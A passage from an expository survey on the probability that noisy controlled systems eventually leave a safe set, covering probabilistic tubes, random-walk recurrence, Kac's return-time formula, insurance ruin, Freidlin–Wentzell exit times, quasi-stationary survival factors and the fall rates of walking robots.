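The probability that this fortune ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so with at least 95% probability the walk stays forever within

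±√((n+1)(log(n+1) + 5.99)).

This comes to ±114 at a thousand steps and ±4,450 at a million, a little under twice the envelope.

Statisticians use such limits to monitor experiments continuously. If there is no effect, the running total of the data behaves like the random walk, and leaving the limits is a false alarm. Balsubramani finds that splitting a stake in this way can produce only the limits for which the integral test gives a finite result, and all of them, because the split that a limit requires has a finite total in exactly those cases. When the result is infinite, the walk is certain to cross the limit, whatever the betting method.

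### Tubes around a planned path

Control engineers have built practical tools on the same estimates, usually to bound how far noise can push a system from the path it would follow without noise. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2025) defines a probabilistic tube as a region around the noise-free path that contains the real path up to a final time T with probability at least 1 − δ. An engineer can then shrink the safe set by the tube's radius on every side and check, with no further probability calculation, that the noise-free path stays inside what is left.

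How the radius depends on T follows the pattern of the two envelopes. If the dynamics neither amplify nor reduce deviations, the radius grows like √T. If the system is contractive, which means that noise-free paths from different starting points approach each other at a steady rate or faster, the radius only grows like

√(log(2T/(δΔt))),

where Δt is the length of the short intervals into which the proof divides the horizon.

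Like the classical proof for random walks, this one divides time into intervals. Applying a Ville-type inequality to the whole horizon T at once gives a radius with a factor that grows exponentially with T. In an example from Liu and colleagues, with a contraction rate of 0.5 and a horizon of 10, this factor is about 148. Using intervals of length 0.05 and adding their risks gives a corresponding term of about 3.3.

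The tighter radius makes some problems solvable. For a chain of three masses joined by springs, a planner based on an older tube found no admissible plan whenever δ was below 0.04. With the new tube, the planner found one at δ = 0.002, and all 3,000 simulated runs stayed within their limits.

In *Concentration of Stochastic System Trajectories with Time-varying Contraction Conditions*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) extend the method to systems whose contraction rate changes over time. They tested it on a model of a vertical take-off aircraft that must reach a goal within 2.5 seconds without hitting three obstacles. At 99.99% probability, the tube's radius is at most 0.54, compared with more than 10 for the older method. They enlarged each obstacle by 0.54, planned a path around the enlarged obstacles, and had no collisions in 10,000 simulated flights.

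Other recent methods divide the risk among steps in a similar way. *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) compares its method with a tube for N steps that allows a risk of δ/N at each step, where δ is the total risk. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) instead uses δ for the per-step risk and requires (1 − δ)^H ≥ 1 − ε, where H is the number of steps and ε is the total risk allowed. For 99% safety, this δ can be at most about one in 100,000 over 1,000 steps and one in 100 million over a million steps.

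Baranowski (2026), in *Uniform High-Probability ISS Tubes for Sampled-Data State Estimation*, builds tubes for the error of a state estimate. The Kalman filter, the standard estimation method, gives narrower bands, but each band covers only a single moment. Many alarms depend on whether the true state could have left its permitted range at any time since the last measurement, which these bands do not show. Baranowski's tube relies on a bound on the largest disturbance over the whole horizon. He notes that this bound may have to increase with the horizon length T, because large disturbances are more likely over a longer horizon.

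None of these guarantees extends to an infinite horizon with a fixed tube, because dividing a finite risk equally among infinitely many steps leaves zero for each step. In the running example, the tail estimate behind the earlier 99% figures gives a tube of ±8.3 for a billion steps, so shrinking the safe set of ±5 by that much leaves it empty.

An unequal split of the risk works over an infinite horizon. If step k receives the share 6/(π²k²) of a total risk of 1%, the shares add up to 1% and each step's limits are finite. The resulting tube is ±7.2 wide at step 1,000, ±9.4 at a million and ±11.2 at a billion, and the state stays inside it forever with at least 99% probability. The tube grows like 2√(log k) standard deviations, as in the last row of the table. At step one billion, it is about a third wider than a tube designed for exactly a billion steps, but it doesn't require choosing a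 final step in advance.

### When limits can really grow

Whether growing limits amount to safety depends on what they stand for. Sometimes they describe how much error people will accept, which can increase with time. A navigator without a satellite fix draws a circle around the ship's estimated position and widens it until the next fix. The ship is safe as long as its true position is in the circle, because the navigator keeps the whole circle away from rocks. The limits used to control false alarms in a continuously monitored experiment can widen in the same way, as can tolerances for following a planned path through open space.

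Walls, lane edges and the temperature at which a battery catches fire stay fixed no matter how long a system runs. A growing tube still correctly describes where the state may be, but it eventually reaches a fixed limit. In the aircraft example, enlarging the obstacles by 0.54 left room for a path. A longer horizon would require enlarging them further, and at some point the gaps between them would close.

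That point may be far off, because √(log T) grows slowly. If the aircraft's controller kept pulling it back at the same rate, the formula of Liu, Ma and colleagues would give an hour-long flight a tube at most about 21% wider than the one for 2.5 seconds. For a machine with a known service life, it is sensible to set fixed limits once, wide enough for that life. Setting limits once doesn't work for a system whose deviations accumulate, because its tube would have to be about 38 times as wide to cover 1,440 times the duration.

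A tolerance that grows but resets at regular intervals stays bounded. The navigator's circle, for example, widens between fixes and shrinks back at each one, so if fixes come regularly it never exceeds a certain size. Under Gaussian noise, the true position therefore almost surely leaves the circle at some point.

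## Recurrence and certain visits to unsafe states (1921–1993)

When the safety limits do not change, the fixed-hazard argument proves only that the system exits them at least once. The theory of recurrence, which began with a question about a random walk through a street grid, proves that exits keep happening forever and gives their long-run frequency. It also shows that the systems that can avoid an unsafe region forever are those that drift to infinity in a safe direction.

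### Walks that return and walks that don't

Pólya (1921), in *Über eine Aufgabe der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung betreffend die Irrfahrt im Straßennetz*, considered a walker who moves at each step to a neighbouring crossing, chosen with equal probability. Each crossing has two neighbours on a line, four in a plane grid and six in a three-dimensional lattice. A walk is recurrent if it returns to its starting point with probability one, and transient otherwise. Pólya proved that the walk is recurrent in one and two dimensions and transient in three or more. Novak's *Pólya's Random Walk Theorem* gives a fairly direct modern proof.

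Whether the walker keeps returning to its start depends on the sum of the return probabilities, as in the Borel–Cantelli lemmas. The walker can be back at the start only after an even number of steps, 2n. By then its likely positions have spread over a region about √n wide in each direction, so for large n the probability of being at the start in d dimensions is about a constant divided by n^(d/2). This is about 0.56/√n on the line, 0.32/n in the plane and 0.23/n^(3/2) in three dimensions. Only the three-dimensional probabilities have a finite sum, so by the first lemma the walker in three dimensions returns only finitely many times, with probability 1.

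The returns are not independent events, so an infinite sum of their probabilities does not by itself prove that the walker will return. But each return puts the walker back in its original situation, and its earlier path does not affect what follows. If ρ is the probability of ever returning, the probability of at least j returns is therefore ρʲ, and the expected number of returns is ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + … = ρ/(1 − ρ). This is infinite only if ρ = 1. In three dimensions the expected number is about 0.52, so ρ is about 34%.

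Recurrent and transient walkers both eventually leave every bounded neighbourhood. A recurrent walker returns to its starting point infinitely often, and each time it has the same positive probability of walking straight out of the neighbourhood. A transient walker visits each crossing only finitely often, and a bounded neighbourhood has finitely many crossings.

### From points to regions

Pólya's definition doesn't help with the running example, because a state with Gaussian noise almost surely never takes the same value twice. Theodore Harris solved this problem in 1956 by considering visits to regions instead of points. A process is Harris recurrent if, from any starting state, it almost surely visits every set of non-negligible size infinitely often. In the running example, these are the sets with positive length.

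Harris's theory applies to Markov chains, which are processes whose next state depends on the past only through the present state. The running example is a Markov chain, and so is a system whose controller has a memory, as long as the state includes the contents of that memory.

Checking every region separately would be impossible, but according to Hairer and Mattingly's summary of the 1956 theorem in *Yet another look at Harris' ergodic theorem for Markov chains*, it is enough to find one "small" set that the process visits infinitely often. A set is small if the next-state distributions from all its points share a common part.

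In the running example, the interval from −2 to 2 is small. Halving moves any state in it to between −1 and 1, so the next state follows a bell curve centred between −1 and 1. The area shared by all these curves is about 0.32. So with probability of about 32%, the next state comes from the shared part, which is the same for every starting point in the interval. Otherwise it comes from the rest of that point's own curve.

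Whenever the lottery picks the shared part, the process starts afresh, so the stretches between fresh starts are independent and follow the same probability law. For any given region, each stretch has the same positive probability of visiting it. With infinitely many stretches, the second Borel–Cantelli lemma then implies that the state visits the region infinitely often. This construction, called the split chain, provides the independent events that the lemma needs, even though the successive states of the process depend on each other.

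Sean Meyn and Richard Tweedie generalized these ideas. In *Stability of Markovian Processes I* (1992), they replace small sets with "petite" sets, for which the common part only has to appear after a random number of steps. They show that a chain is Harris recurrent exactly when there is a petite set that it reaches with probability one from every start. In a companion paper, *Generalized Resolvents and Harris Recurrence of Markov Processes* (1992), they prove the same result for continuous time. Their textbook, *Markov Chains and Stochastic Stability* (1993), became the standard reference.

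A Harris recurrent chain must also be irreducible, which means that from any start it has a positive probability of reaching any region of non-negligible size at some time. In the running example, a single shock can do this. In a system with several components, the noise may act directly on only one of them, as when a gust changes a vehicle's speed immediately but its position only a step later. For a linear system x(k+1) = A x(k) + B w(k) with Gaussian noise and d components, the condition for irreducibility is that the matrix with the blocks A^(d−1)B, …, AB, B has rank d. Control engineers call this controllability and usually require it so that they can steer the system anywhere. If the noise enters in the same place as the controller's actions, it can then push the system anywhere too.

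Irreducibility fails if the noise can vanish. For example, a state that starts at 1 and is multiplied by exp(w(k) − ½) at every step never becomes negative.

### A stability proof that also proves failure

Meyn and Tweedie use a drift condition to show that a chain reaches a petite set. The condition concerns the expected one-step change in a function V, which assigns a nonnegative number to every state and grows without limit as the state moves far away. F. G. Foster introduced this kind of test for chains with countably many states. *Foster-type criteria for Markov chains on general spaces* gives the intuition that the chain tends to drift towards some small region and does not wander too far when it steps out of it.

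For the running example, V(x) = x² works. Halving the state divides its square by four, and the shock adds its variance of 1, so the expected change is

x²/4 + 1 − x² = 1 − 0.75x².

This is negative once |x| exceeds √(4/3) ≈ 1.155, which is also the standard deviation the state settles to. The two numbers agree because the average change of x² must be zero in the long run.

Outside the interval from −2 to 2, V falls by at least 2 per step on average. Since V cannot go below zero, the average number of steps from x to the interval is at most x²/2. From the edge of the safe set, this bound is 12.5 steps, though the state actually takes only about two on average. The state therefore returns to the interval infinitely often and, by Lévy's lemma, also leaves the safe set infinitely often.

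Control engineers call V a Lyapunov function and would correctly read the same calculation as a proof that the system is stable. A stable system under Gaussian noise keeps returning to places from which the noise can push it out of the safe region, so the proof of stability is also half of the proof that the system eventually fails. The same reasoning applies to any unsafe region of positive length, however short or remote. With probability 1, the running example visits the interval from 100 to 101 infinitely often.

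A weaker drift condition is enough for recurrence. If V does not rise on average outside some bounded set, and all bounded sets are petite, the chain is Harris recurrent. Pólya's walk on the line is an example. With V equal to the distance from the start, the expected change is zero everywhere except at the start. The walker always returns, but the average return time is infinite. A fixed average fall in V, as in the running example, makes the average return time finite, which Meyn and Tweedie call positive Harris recurrence. *A Note on Foster–Lyapunov Drift Condition for Recurrence of Markov Chains* (2017) settled a question from the 1993 textbook by proving that the weaker condition is also necessary for recurrence, so every recurrent chain has a suitable V, though finding it may be hard.

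### How often the state is outside

A positive Harris recurrent chain has exactly one stationary distribution, a distribution of states that does not change from one step to the next. Under this distribution, the state in the running example is outside the safe set in about 1.5 of every 100,000 steps.

Kac (1947), in *On the Notion of Recurrence in Discrete Stochastic Processes*, connected this fraction to waiting times. He was comparing two versions of an old result of Henri Poincaré, that mechanical systems return close to their earlier states, and asked how long a return takes on average. If a stationary process is in a set A with probability π(A), and it cannot avoid A forever, then the mean time from one visit to the next is

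1/π(A).

A counting argument makes this plausible. In a long run of N steps there are about π(A)N visits, and the gaps between them add up to about N, so the average gap is 1/π(A). For exits in the running example, this is about 67,000 steps. A controller that left only a tenth of the state at each step, instead of half, would lengthen the gap to about 1.5 million steps. In the original system, the mean gap between visits to the interval from 100 to 101 is about 10¹⁶³¹ steps, so a set that is visited infinitely often can still pose very little danger.

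Kac's formula fails without his condition that the process cannot avoid A forever. In the system where a single coin toss sends the state permanently outside or permanently inside, the state is outside with probability ½, so the formula would give a mean gap of 2 steps. But a trajectory that is outside once is outside at every step, so the true gap is 1. When a fraction D of trajectories never visits A, the correct mean gap is (1 − D)/π(A), which here is ½ ÷ ½ = 1.

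Kac's formula gives the mean time between visits to the unsafe set, not the mean time to the first exit. The two differ because exits cluster. A state that has just left the safe set is still near the limit at the next step, so it is more likely than usual to be outside again. A gap of one step has the same weight in Kac's average as a gap of 100,000, so the average is shorter than the typical wait of a system that starts in the middle of the safe set.

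In the running example the effect is slight, because halving the state quickly brings it back inside the limits. About 0.9% of exits are followed by another state outside at the next step, and the mean first exit time from 0 is about 1% longer than Kac's figure. If the controller instead removes only 1% of the deviation at each step, and the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.163 instead of 1, the stationary distribution is the same. The state is therefore outside just as often, and Kac's mean gap is again 67,000 steps. But three out of four states outside the limits are now followed by another one, and the mean first exit time is about half a million steps.

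Kac discussed a remedy that the physicist Marian Smoluchowski had used decades earlier, ignoring immediate repeats and counting only the steps between leaving A and coming back to it. Kac pointed out that this matters for processes in continuous time because the ordinary mean gap shrinks to zero as an observer checks the process at ever shorter intervals. The next observation nearly always finds the process where it was, and Kac called such a return "a fake recurrence". For the sluggish controller, Smoluchowski's definition gives about 266,000 steps, which is only about half the mean first exit time because the state often returns inside for a few steps and then leaves again.

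An engineer who estimates the time to first failure by inverting the long-run share of unsafe steps can therefore get a figure that is much too short, in this case by a factor of seven. The time to first failure depends on the survival factor, the number by which the survival probability is multiplied at each step in the long run, and the stationary distribution alone does not determine this factor.

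### Returning or drifting away

Under persistent unbounded noise, even a system that is not recurrent eventually leaves a bounded safe set. Meyn and Tweedie proved a decomposition theorem for a broad class of chains that includes all chains with countably many states and the controllable linear systems with Gaussian noise. From any start, with probability one, the trajectory either goes to infinity, visiting each bounded region only finitely often, or enters a Harris set, an absorbing set (one the state never leaves) within which the chain is Harris recurrent.

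A trajectory that stays in a bounded safe set forever does not go to infinity, so it must enter a Harris set. If the noise can carry the state from anywhere to any region of positive size, a Harris set must contain almost all of the state space, including almost all of the unsafe region. The trajectory then visits the unsafe region infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption, so the probability of permanent safety is zero.

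This argument works without a lower limit on the hazard or a pull towards the centre. It fails if a Harris set lies inside the safe set, as can happen when shocks have a maximum size.

If the safe set is unbounded, a recurrent system still visits every unsafe region of positive size, as the running example does when only states below −5 are unsafe. A transient system may miss it. Brownian motion, like the random walk, is recurrent in one and two dimensions and transient above, as Berglund (2021), in *Long-time dynamics of stochastic differential equations*, notes. Suppose that it starts in three-dimensional space at distance r from the centre of a ball of radius 1, and that the ball is the unsafe region. *Brownian Motion, "Diverse and Undulating"* (2007) derives the probability that it ever hits the ball, which is

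1/r.

The derivation uses potential theory, the mathematics of gravitational and electric fields. Regard the hitting probability as a function of the starting point. Brownian motion leaves a small sphere around its starting point equally in all directions, so the probability at the centre of the sphere must equal the average over its surface. In three dimensions, the only functions of distance with this property have the form a + b/r. The probability of hitting the ball before reaching a large distance R is 1 at r = 1 and 0 at r = R, so it equals

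(1/r − 1/R) / (1 − 1/R),

which tends to 1/r as R grows. In two dimensions the corresponding functions are a + b log r, and the probability is 1 − log r/log R, which tends to 1.

From a starting distance of 10, the motion has only a 10% chance of hitting the ball in space, but it is certain to hit a disc of the same radius in the plane. Hitting the disc can take a long time, since the motion has a one in six chance of getting a million radii away first.

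### The insurer that survives

Insurance mathematicians met the same distinction in the problem of ruin, where the safe set has a lower limit but no upper one, as it does for Cantelli's insurer. Historians usually begin with Filip Lundberg's doctoral thesis of 1903, which described total claims as a random process. But according to Englund and Martin-Löf, in *Lundberg, Ernest Filip Oskar*, he studied the probability of ruin only in work from 1926. Lundberg, who was running an insurance company at the time, wrote much of his theory in Swedish and in such an unusual notation that many scholars gave up on it. Harald Cramér worked out the notation and gave a clear account of the theory in 1930.

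The simplest version replaces separate claims with Brownian noise. If capital starts at x and grows on average by m per year, with yearly fluctuations of standard deviation s, the probability that ruin ever happens is

exp(−2mx/s²).

Bai and Luo (2016), in *Parisian Ruin of the Brownian Motion Risk Model*, cite this as a well-known exact result. A fair-game argument proves it. Let X be the current capital and consider the quantity exp(−2mX/s²). The upward drift of X lowers this quantity, while the fluctuations raise its average because the exponential function is curved. The factor 2m/s² makes the two effects cancel exactly, so the expected value never changes. The quantity starts at exp(−2mx/s²), equals 1 at ruin, and tends to 0 if the capital grows forever. Ruin and endless growth are the only two outcomes, so the probability of ruin must equal the starting value.

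With m = 0.1, s = 1 and x = 10, the probability of ruin is e⁻², or about 13.5%. The insurer therefore has about an 86.5% chance of surviving forever, even though the Gaussian noise never weakens and the average yearly gain is only a tenth of the typical fluctuation. If the insurer checks its accounts only once a year, dips between checks do not count, and the probability of ruin falls to about 12%.

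Most of the risk of ruin comes in the early years. Bai and Luo also give an exact formula for a finite horizon, which puts the probability of ruin at 9.0% within 100 years and 13.53% within 1,000 years. All later years together add only about 5 in 100,000. An insurer that is still solvent after 1,000 years typically has capital of around 100, which fluctuations are very unlikely to exhaust.

Bai and Luo state an exact formula for the probability of ruin when capital also earns interest at a constant rate. At 2% a year, with the other numbers unchanged, the probability drops from 13.5% to 0.85%. In control terms the system is unstable, since any surplus feeds its own growth and nothing pulls the capital back to a resting value. This instability protects the insurer because it drives the capital away from the ruin level, which is the only limit that matters here.

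An upper limit on capital removes this protection. Lundberg pointed out that premiums would have to vary to keep the capital from growing indefinitely, and real companies pay dividends. Pleischl (2014), in *The Cramer Lundberg ruin model*, analyses an insurer that pays out everything above a fixed barrier. The insurer can avoid ruin only if its surplus grows to infinity, which the barrier prevents, so ruin becomes certain.

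Ruin may still be very far away. If the insurer in the example pays out all capital above a barrier of 50, it has about the same 13.5% chance as before of being ruined before it reaches the barrier. If it does reach the barrier, ruin takes a further 1.1 million years on average. Raising the barrier to 100 increases this average to about 24 billion years.

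## How fast the probability of survival falls (from 1940)

The insurer with a dividend barrier faces certain ruin, but it takes about a million years with one barrier and 24 billion with another. Comparing such systems therefore requires knowing how fast the probability of survival falls. For weak noise, physicists found that the mean time to failure grows exponentially with the difficulty of leaving the safe set. Probabilists later found that, for noise of any strength, the survival probability eventually shrinks by the same factor at every step, which can be found with a standard matrix calculation.

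### The cheapest way out

In 1940 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers studied how long a molecule takes to react. He modelled it as a particle in a valley. The slope pulls the particle towards the valley floor, collisions push it about at random, and the reaction happens when collisions carry it over a ridge into the next valley. In the simplest version, the particle's position follows

dx = −U′(x) dt + e dW,

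where U is the height of the landscape, dW is Gaussian noise in continuous time and e is the strength of that noise. If the ridge is ΔU higher than the floor, the mean time to cross it is about

2π / √(U″(floor) × |U″(ridge)|) × exp(2ΔU/e²).

In *Kramers' law*, Berglund (2011) traces the exponential part to the chemists Jacobus van 't Hoff and Svante Arrhenius. Kramers and Henry Eyring added the factor in front of it, which is larger when the floor and the ridge are flatter. Mathematicians did not fully prove the formula for several dimensions until 2004.

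Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell proved a more general version of the exponential part in the early 1970s, according to *The Eyring-Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles* (2008). Their theorem covers systems of the form dx = f(x) dt + e dW in a bounded safe set, where without noise every state in the set would return to the same resting point. As e tends to zero, the mean exit time grows like

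exp(V/e²),

where V is the cost of the cheapest route from the resting point to the boundary. A route φ that takes time T costs

½ ∫₀ᵀ |φ′(t) − f(φ(t))|² dt.

Each route has an action, which is zero if the route follows the rule f and grows with the push the noise must supply to depart from f. For weak noise, the probability that the state follows a given route closely is about exp(−action/e²), so nearly all exits happen along the exit route with the smallest action.

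For a controller that pulls the state back in proportion to its distance from 0, the system is dx = −ax dt + e dW. If the limits are at ±L, the cost of a route is the integral of ½(φ′ + aφ)², and

½(φ′ + aφ)² = ½(φ′ − aφ)² + 2aφφ′.

The last term integrates to aL² for every route from 0 to L. The other term on the right is never negative, and it vanishes if φ′ = aφ, so

V = aL².

The most likely path from 0 to L is the path the system normally takes from L back to 0, in reverse. Along it, the noise pushes with twice the strength of the controller's pull. Half of that push cancels the pull, and the other half moves the state outwards.

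Halving the noise quadruples the exponent V/e². If a and L are both 1, reducing e from 0.5 to 0.25 raises exp(V/e²) from about 55 to about 8.9 million. Doubling the distance to the limits also quadruples the exponent, but doubling the controller's pull only doubles it.

Jung (2012), in *Exit times for multivariate autoregressive processes*, proves the corresponding result for discrete time. If the state keeps a fraction a of its value from one step to the next, the cost is

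V = (1 − a²)L²/2.

In both continuous and discrete time, V/e² is half the squared distance to the limit, measured in long-run standard deviations. For the running example, this ratio is 9.375.

The most likely route out of the running example passes through 0.625, 1.25, 2.5 and finally 5, which is again the reverse of the noise-free path back to 0. The last three shocks are about 0.9, 1.9 and 3.75. Half the sum of the squared shocks is 9.375 for this route and 12.5 for a single shock of 5 from the state 0, which makes the single shock about 23 times less likely on this estimate. Exits therefore usually need two or three unusual shocks in the same direction.

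The exponential alone gives 11,800 steps for the running example, while the true mean exit time is about 67,800. The theorem does not specify the factor in front of the exponential, which is about 5.7 here. The factor is about 40 for the sluggish controller of the previous section, which has the same long-run distribution of states, so that distribution determines the exponent but not the factor.

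Halving the size of the shocks in the running example would raise the exponent to 37.5 and the mean exit time to about 2 × 10¹⁷ steps. At one step per millisecond, the mean exit time would rise from 68 seconds to 6.7 million years. No controller could achieve nearly as much against the original noise, because even resetting the state to 0 before every shock only raises the exponent to 12.5. In continuous time, a stronger pull increases V without limit, but in discrete time the whole shock arrives before the controller can respond.

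Freidlin and Wentzell also showed that if one boundary point is easier to reach than all others, exits concentrate there as the noise weakens. In the running example, both limits are equally easy to reach. Moving only the upper limit from 5 to 6 would roughly halve the failure rate, and about 99% of the remaining exits would be at −5. Moving the upper limit beyond 6 would reduce failures little further unless the lower limit moved too.

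Weak noise pushes the state away from its resting point many times before the system exits, and each excursion starts afresh because the state keeps returning. Berglund's sketch of the proof uses this picture to calculate the mean exit time. The same picture explains Martin Day's 1983 theorem that the exit time divided by its mean follows an exponential distribution in the limit of weak noise. About half of all trajectories then fail before 69% of the mean exit time, and about 5% fail before 5% of it. In the running example, one run in twenty fails within about 3,500 steps.

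Outside disturbances are often fast and chaotic rather than truly random. *Chaotic Kramers' Law* (2025) extends the formula to these disturbances and applies it to a possible collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation.

### The distribution of the survivors

For noise that is not weak, the calculation starts from the trajectories that have survived so far. Their distribution at first depends on where they started, but under fairly general conditions it settles into a fixed shape, the quasi-stationary distribution. Akiva Yaglom found the first such limit in 1947, for the size of a population that is certain to die out but has not yet done so. John Darroch and Eugene Seneta proved in 1965 that a Markov chain with finitely many safe states has exactly one quasi-stationary distribution if it can get from each safe state to every other.

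Once the survivors have this distribution, the same fraction of them fails at every step. The survival probability therefore shrinks by a fixed factor, the survival factor ρ. A system with two safe states, calm and edge, is enough to show how to find it:

| From | To calm | To edge | To failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Edge | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The first two columns of numbers form a matrix Q of the transition probabilities between safe states. Let the row vector p contain the probabilities of starting in calm and edge. The entries of pQⁿ are the probabilities of being in each safe state after n steps without having failed, and their sum is the survival probability P(τ > n).

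A quasi-stationary distribution μ keeps its shape when multiplied by Q, so

μQ = ρμ.

This equation means that ρ is an eigenvalue of Q and μ is the corresponding left eigenvector. The eigenvalues of this Q are the solutions of λ² − 1.39λ + 0.391 = 0, which are 0.99836 and 0.39164. The larger one is the survival factor ρ. Its eigenvector μ puts 98.36% of the survivors in calm and 1.64% at the edge. Since a tenth of the survivors at the edge fail at each step, the long-run hazard is 0.164%, which equals 1 − ρ.

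Any starting distribution is a combination of the two eigenvectors, and each further step multiplies each part by its own eigenvalue. For a system that starts calm,

P(τ > n) = 1.0027 × 0.99836ⁿ − 0.0027 × 0.39164ⁿ.

The second term is negligible after a few steps, which leaves a constant times ρⁿ. The constant is 1.0027 for a calm start and 0.838 for a start at the edge. Starting at the edge therefore lowers the survival probability by about a sixth but does not change the rate of decay. The mean time to failure is 610 steps from a calm start and 510 from the edge, both near 1/(1 − ρ), which is 608.

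The hazard for a system that starts at the edge is 10% at the first step, then 4.4%, 1.9% and 0.9%, and it keeps falling towards 0.164%. It falls because trajectories still at the edge are more likely to fail, which leaves mostly calm ones among the survivors, and not because the system becomes safer over time. For a system that starts calm, the hazard rises from zero to the same level. Population biologists call this constant level a mortality plateau. Champagnat and Villemonais (2018) prove in *Lyapunov criteria for uniform convergence of conditional distributions of absorbed Markov processes* that such a plateau exists for several competing species if failure means that any one of them dies out.

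The fixed-hazard argument from the section on the Borel–Cantelli lemmas gives no bound here for single steps, because the smallest one-step hazard is zero. Over two steps, the probability of failure is at least 0.1% from either state, which proves that failure is certain. But this bound is equivalent to only 0.05% per step, about a third of the true long-run hazard.

If the state can take any value in an interval, an integral replaces the matrix. According to *Persistence exponents in Markov chains* (2017), the leading eigenvalue of the transition rule restricted to a set gives the rate at which the probability of staying in that set decays. Aurzada and Kettner (2018) use this approach in *Persistence exponents via perturbation theory* to study processes of the same type as the running example. In practice, one can divide the interval into a few hundred short pieces and calculate the largest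 eigenvalue of the resulting matrix.

In the running example, the survival factor is about 0.9999852, so the long-run hazard is about 1.48 in 100,000. The table compares the true survival probability starting from state 0 with the upper bound based on the smallest one-step hazard, 5.7 in 10 million.

| Steps | Upper bound from the smallest hazard | True survival probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.94% | 98.5% |
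| 10,000 | 99.4% | 86% |
| 100,000 | 94% | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | 56% | 0.00004% |

The true decay is about 26 times faster than the bound, so half of all trajectories fail within about 47,000 steps rather than the 1.2 million the bound gives. The bound treats every survivor as if it were at 0, but survivors spread out with a standard deviation of about 1.15, and most failures come from the few already well away from 0.

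### Conditions for a single survival factor

With infinitely many states, the distribution of survivors may not settle, or its limit may depend on the starting state. Champagnat and Villemonais (2014), in *Exponential convergence to quasi-stationary distribution and Q-process*, found two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for this distribution to converge to one limit, exponentially fast and at the same rate from every start. First, after some fixed time, the distributions of survivors from all starting states must share a common part. Second, no starting state can give an overwhelmingly better chance of survival than a start drawn from this common part.

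In exact terms, there must be a probability distribution ν on the safe set, a time t₀ and positive constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every safe state x,

(A1) P(X(t₀) ∈ A | τ > t₀, start x) ≥ c₁ ν(A) for every set A of safe states,

(A2) P(τ > t | start ν) ≥ c₂ P(τ > t | start x) for every t ≥ 0.

The distance between the distribution of the survivors at time t and the quasi-stationary distribution is then at most

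2(1 − c₁c₂)^⌊t/t₀⌋,

where ⌊t/t₀⌋ is the number of complete periods of length t₀. The distance here is total variation on a scale from 0 to 2.

For the two-state system, t₀ can be a single step. After one step, survivors that started calm are at the edge with probability 1%, and survivors that started at the edge are still there with probability 44%. The common part of these two distributions is 1% at the edge and 56% in calm, so c₁ is about 0.57. A system started from the common part is nearly as likely to survive as one started calm, so c₂ is about 0.997. The bound on the distance is therefore multiplied by 0.44 at each step and is 0.0005 after ten steps. In the long run, the actual distance is multiplied by 0.39 at each step, which is the ratio of the two eigenvalues.

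The running example also meets both conditions. The distributions from the two edges of the safe set overlap by only about 1.2% after one step, but by more than half after three. Starting points in the overlap are mostly near 0 and are almost as likely to survive as any other, so the bound at least halves every three steps. Convergence is actually faster, because the influence of the starting point nearly halves at every step.

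Condition (A2) can fail if the system wears out. Suppose that a new machine becomes worn with probability 0.1% at each step and never becomes new again, and that a worn machine fails with probability 1% at each step. Survivors that started worn are still worn, so the common part can contain only worn machines. But the ratio of a new machine's survival probability to a worn one's grows without limit, which violates (A2). This system has two quasi-stationary distributions. In the first, reached by starting worn, all survivors are worn and the survival factor is 0.99. In the second, reached by starting new, 10% of survivors are worn and the survival factor is 0.999.

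In *Selection principles for quasi-stationary distributions and reinforcement processes*, Benaïm, Berah and Germain (2026) describe such finite systems in general. They group states that can reach each other into classes and give each class its own survival factor. A class has its own quasi-stationary distribution if every other class reachable from it has a smaller factor. If worn machines were the more durable ones, every start would lead to the same long-run factor.

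Condition (A1) fails in the version of the running example that counts only states below −5 as unsafe. A state of 1,000 needs about eight steps to get near 0, and a state of a million needs about eighteen, so no fixed t₀ is long enough for every start. *General criteria for the study of quasi-stationarity* (Champagnat and Villemonais, 2018) covers this case with a bound that depends on the starting state. Its theorem applies to any system x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + w(k) with Gaussian noise in every direction, if f pulls distant states inwards by ever larger amounts. The safe set can be highly irregular, as long as it has positive size. Removing the upper limit halves the long-run hazard of the running example, to about 7.4 in a million.

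*Invariance entropy, quasi-stationary measures and control sets* (Colonius, 2018) uses quasi-stationary distributions to study how much information a controller needs to keep a system in a given set. It allows the survival factor to equal one, in which case the distribution is stationary. For a bounded safe set and Gaussian noise that never fades, the factor is below one.

### Walking machines

Byl and Tedrake used the same eigenvalue calculation to predict how far walking machines get before they fall. For the rimless wheel on a randomly varying slope, they represented the possible speeds by 250 values and added one state for a wheel that has failed to complete a step. They used 601 possible slopes per footstep to calculate the probabilities of moving between these states.

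Their matrix includes the failure state, so its largest eigenvalue is 1 and corresponds to the stopped wheel. The second is 0.999998446, the survival factor, which gives the mean of about 643,600 footsteps. The third is 0.50009, so about half of the remaining influence of the starting speed disappears with each footstep, much as in the running example. The mean number of steps varies by less than 1% over the starting speeds they examined. By the exponential law, half of all wheels stop within about 446,000 steps.

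Byl and Tedrake found that most failures are sudden transitions from speeds that the wheel often has, rather than the result of gradual slowing.

Their second model, the compass gait walker, has two stiff legs with masses at the hip and partway along each leg. It has no motor and walks downhill. On a constant slope of 4 degrees it can walk forever. When the slope varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, it takes about 180,000 steps on average before it falls. A walker with a different distribution of mass can also walk forever on the constant slope, but it takes only about 20 steps on the random terrain. Byl and Tedrake therefore replace the question "Is your walker stable?" with "How stable is your walker?" in their slides for an earlier talk, *Stability of passive dynamic walking on uneven terrain*.

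Byl and Tedrake also designed controllers to maximise the mean number of steps. Their powered walker has a hip motor and pushes off with a fixed impulse at each step, and the controller chooses a target angle between the legs once per step. They assigned a reward of one to each step completed without a fall and searched for the choices with the largest expected total reward. Because the mean is about 1/(1 − ρ), this is nearly the same as maximising the survival factor ρ. The optimisation is approximate, partly because they gave later steps less weight so that the calculation would converge.

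The powered walker crosses terrain that is flat on average, with Gaussian height differences between footholds. The table shows the mean number of steps before a fall for two controllers. The "blind" controller uses only the general roughness of the terrain, and the other also uses the height of the next foothold.

| Standard deviation of height | Blind | One foothold ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | about 10,000 | more than 1 billion |
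| 1 cm | 76 | 12,000 |

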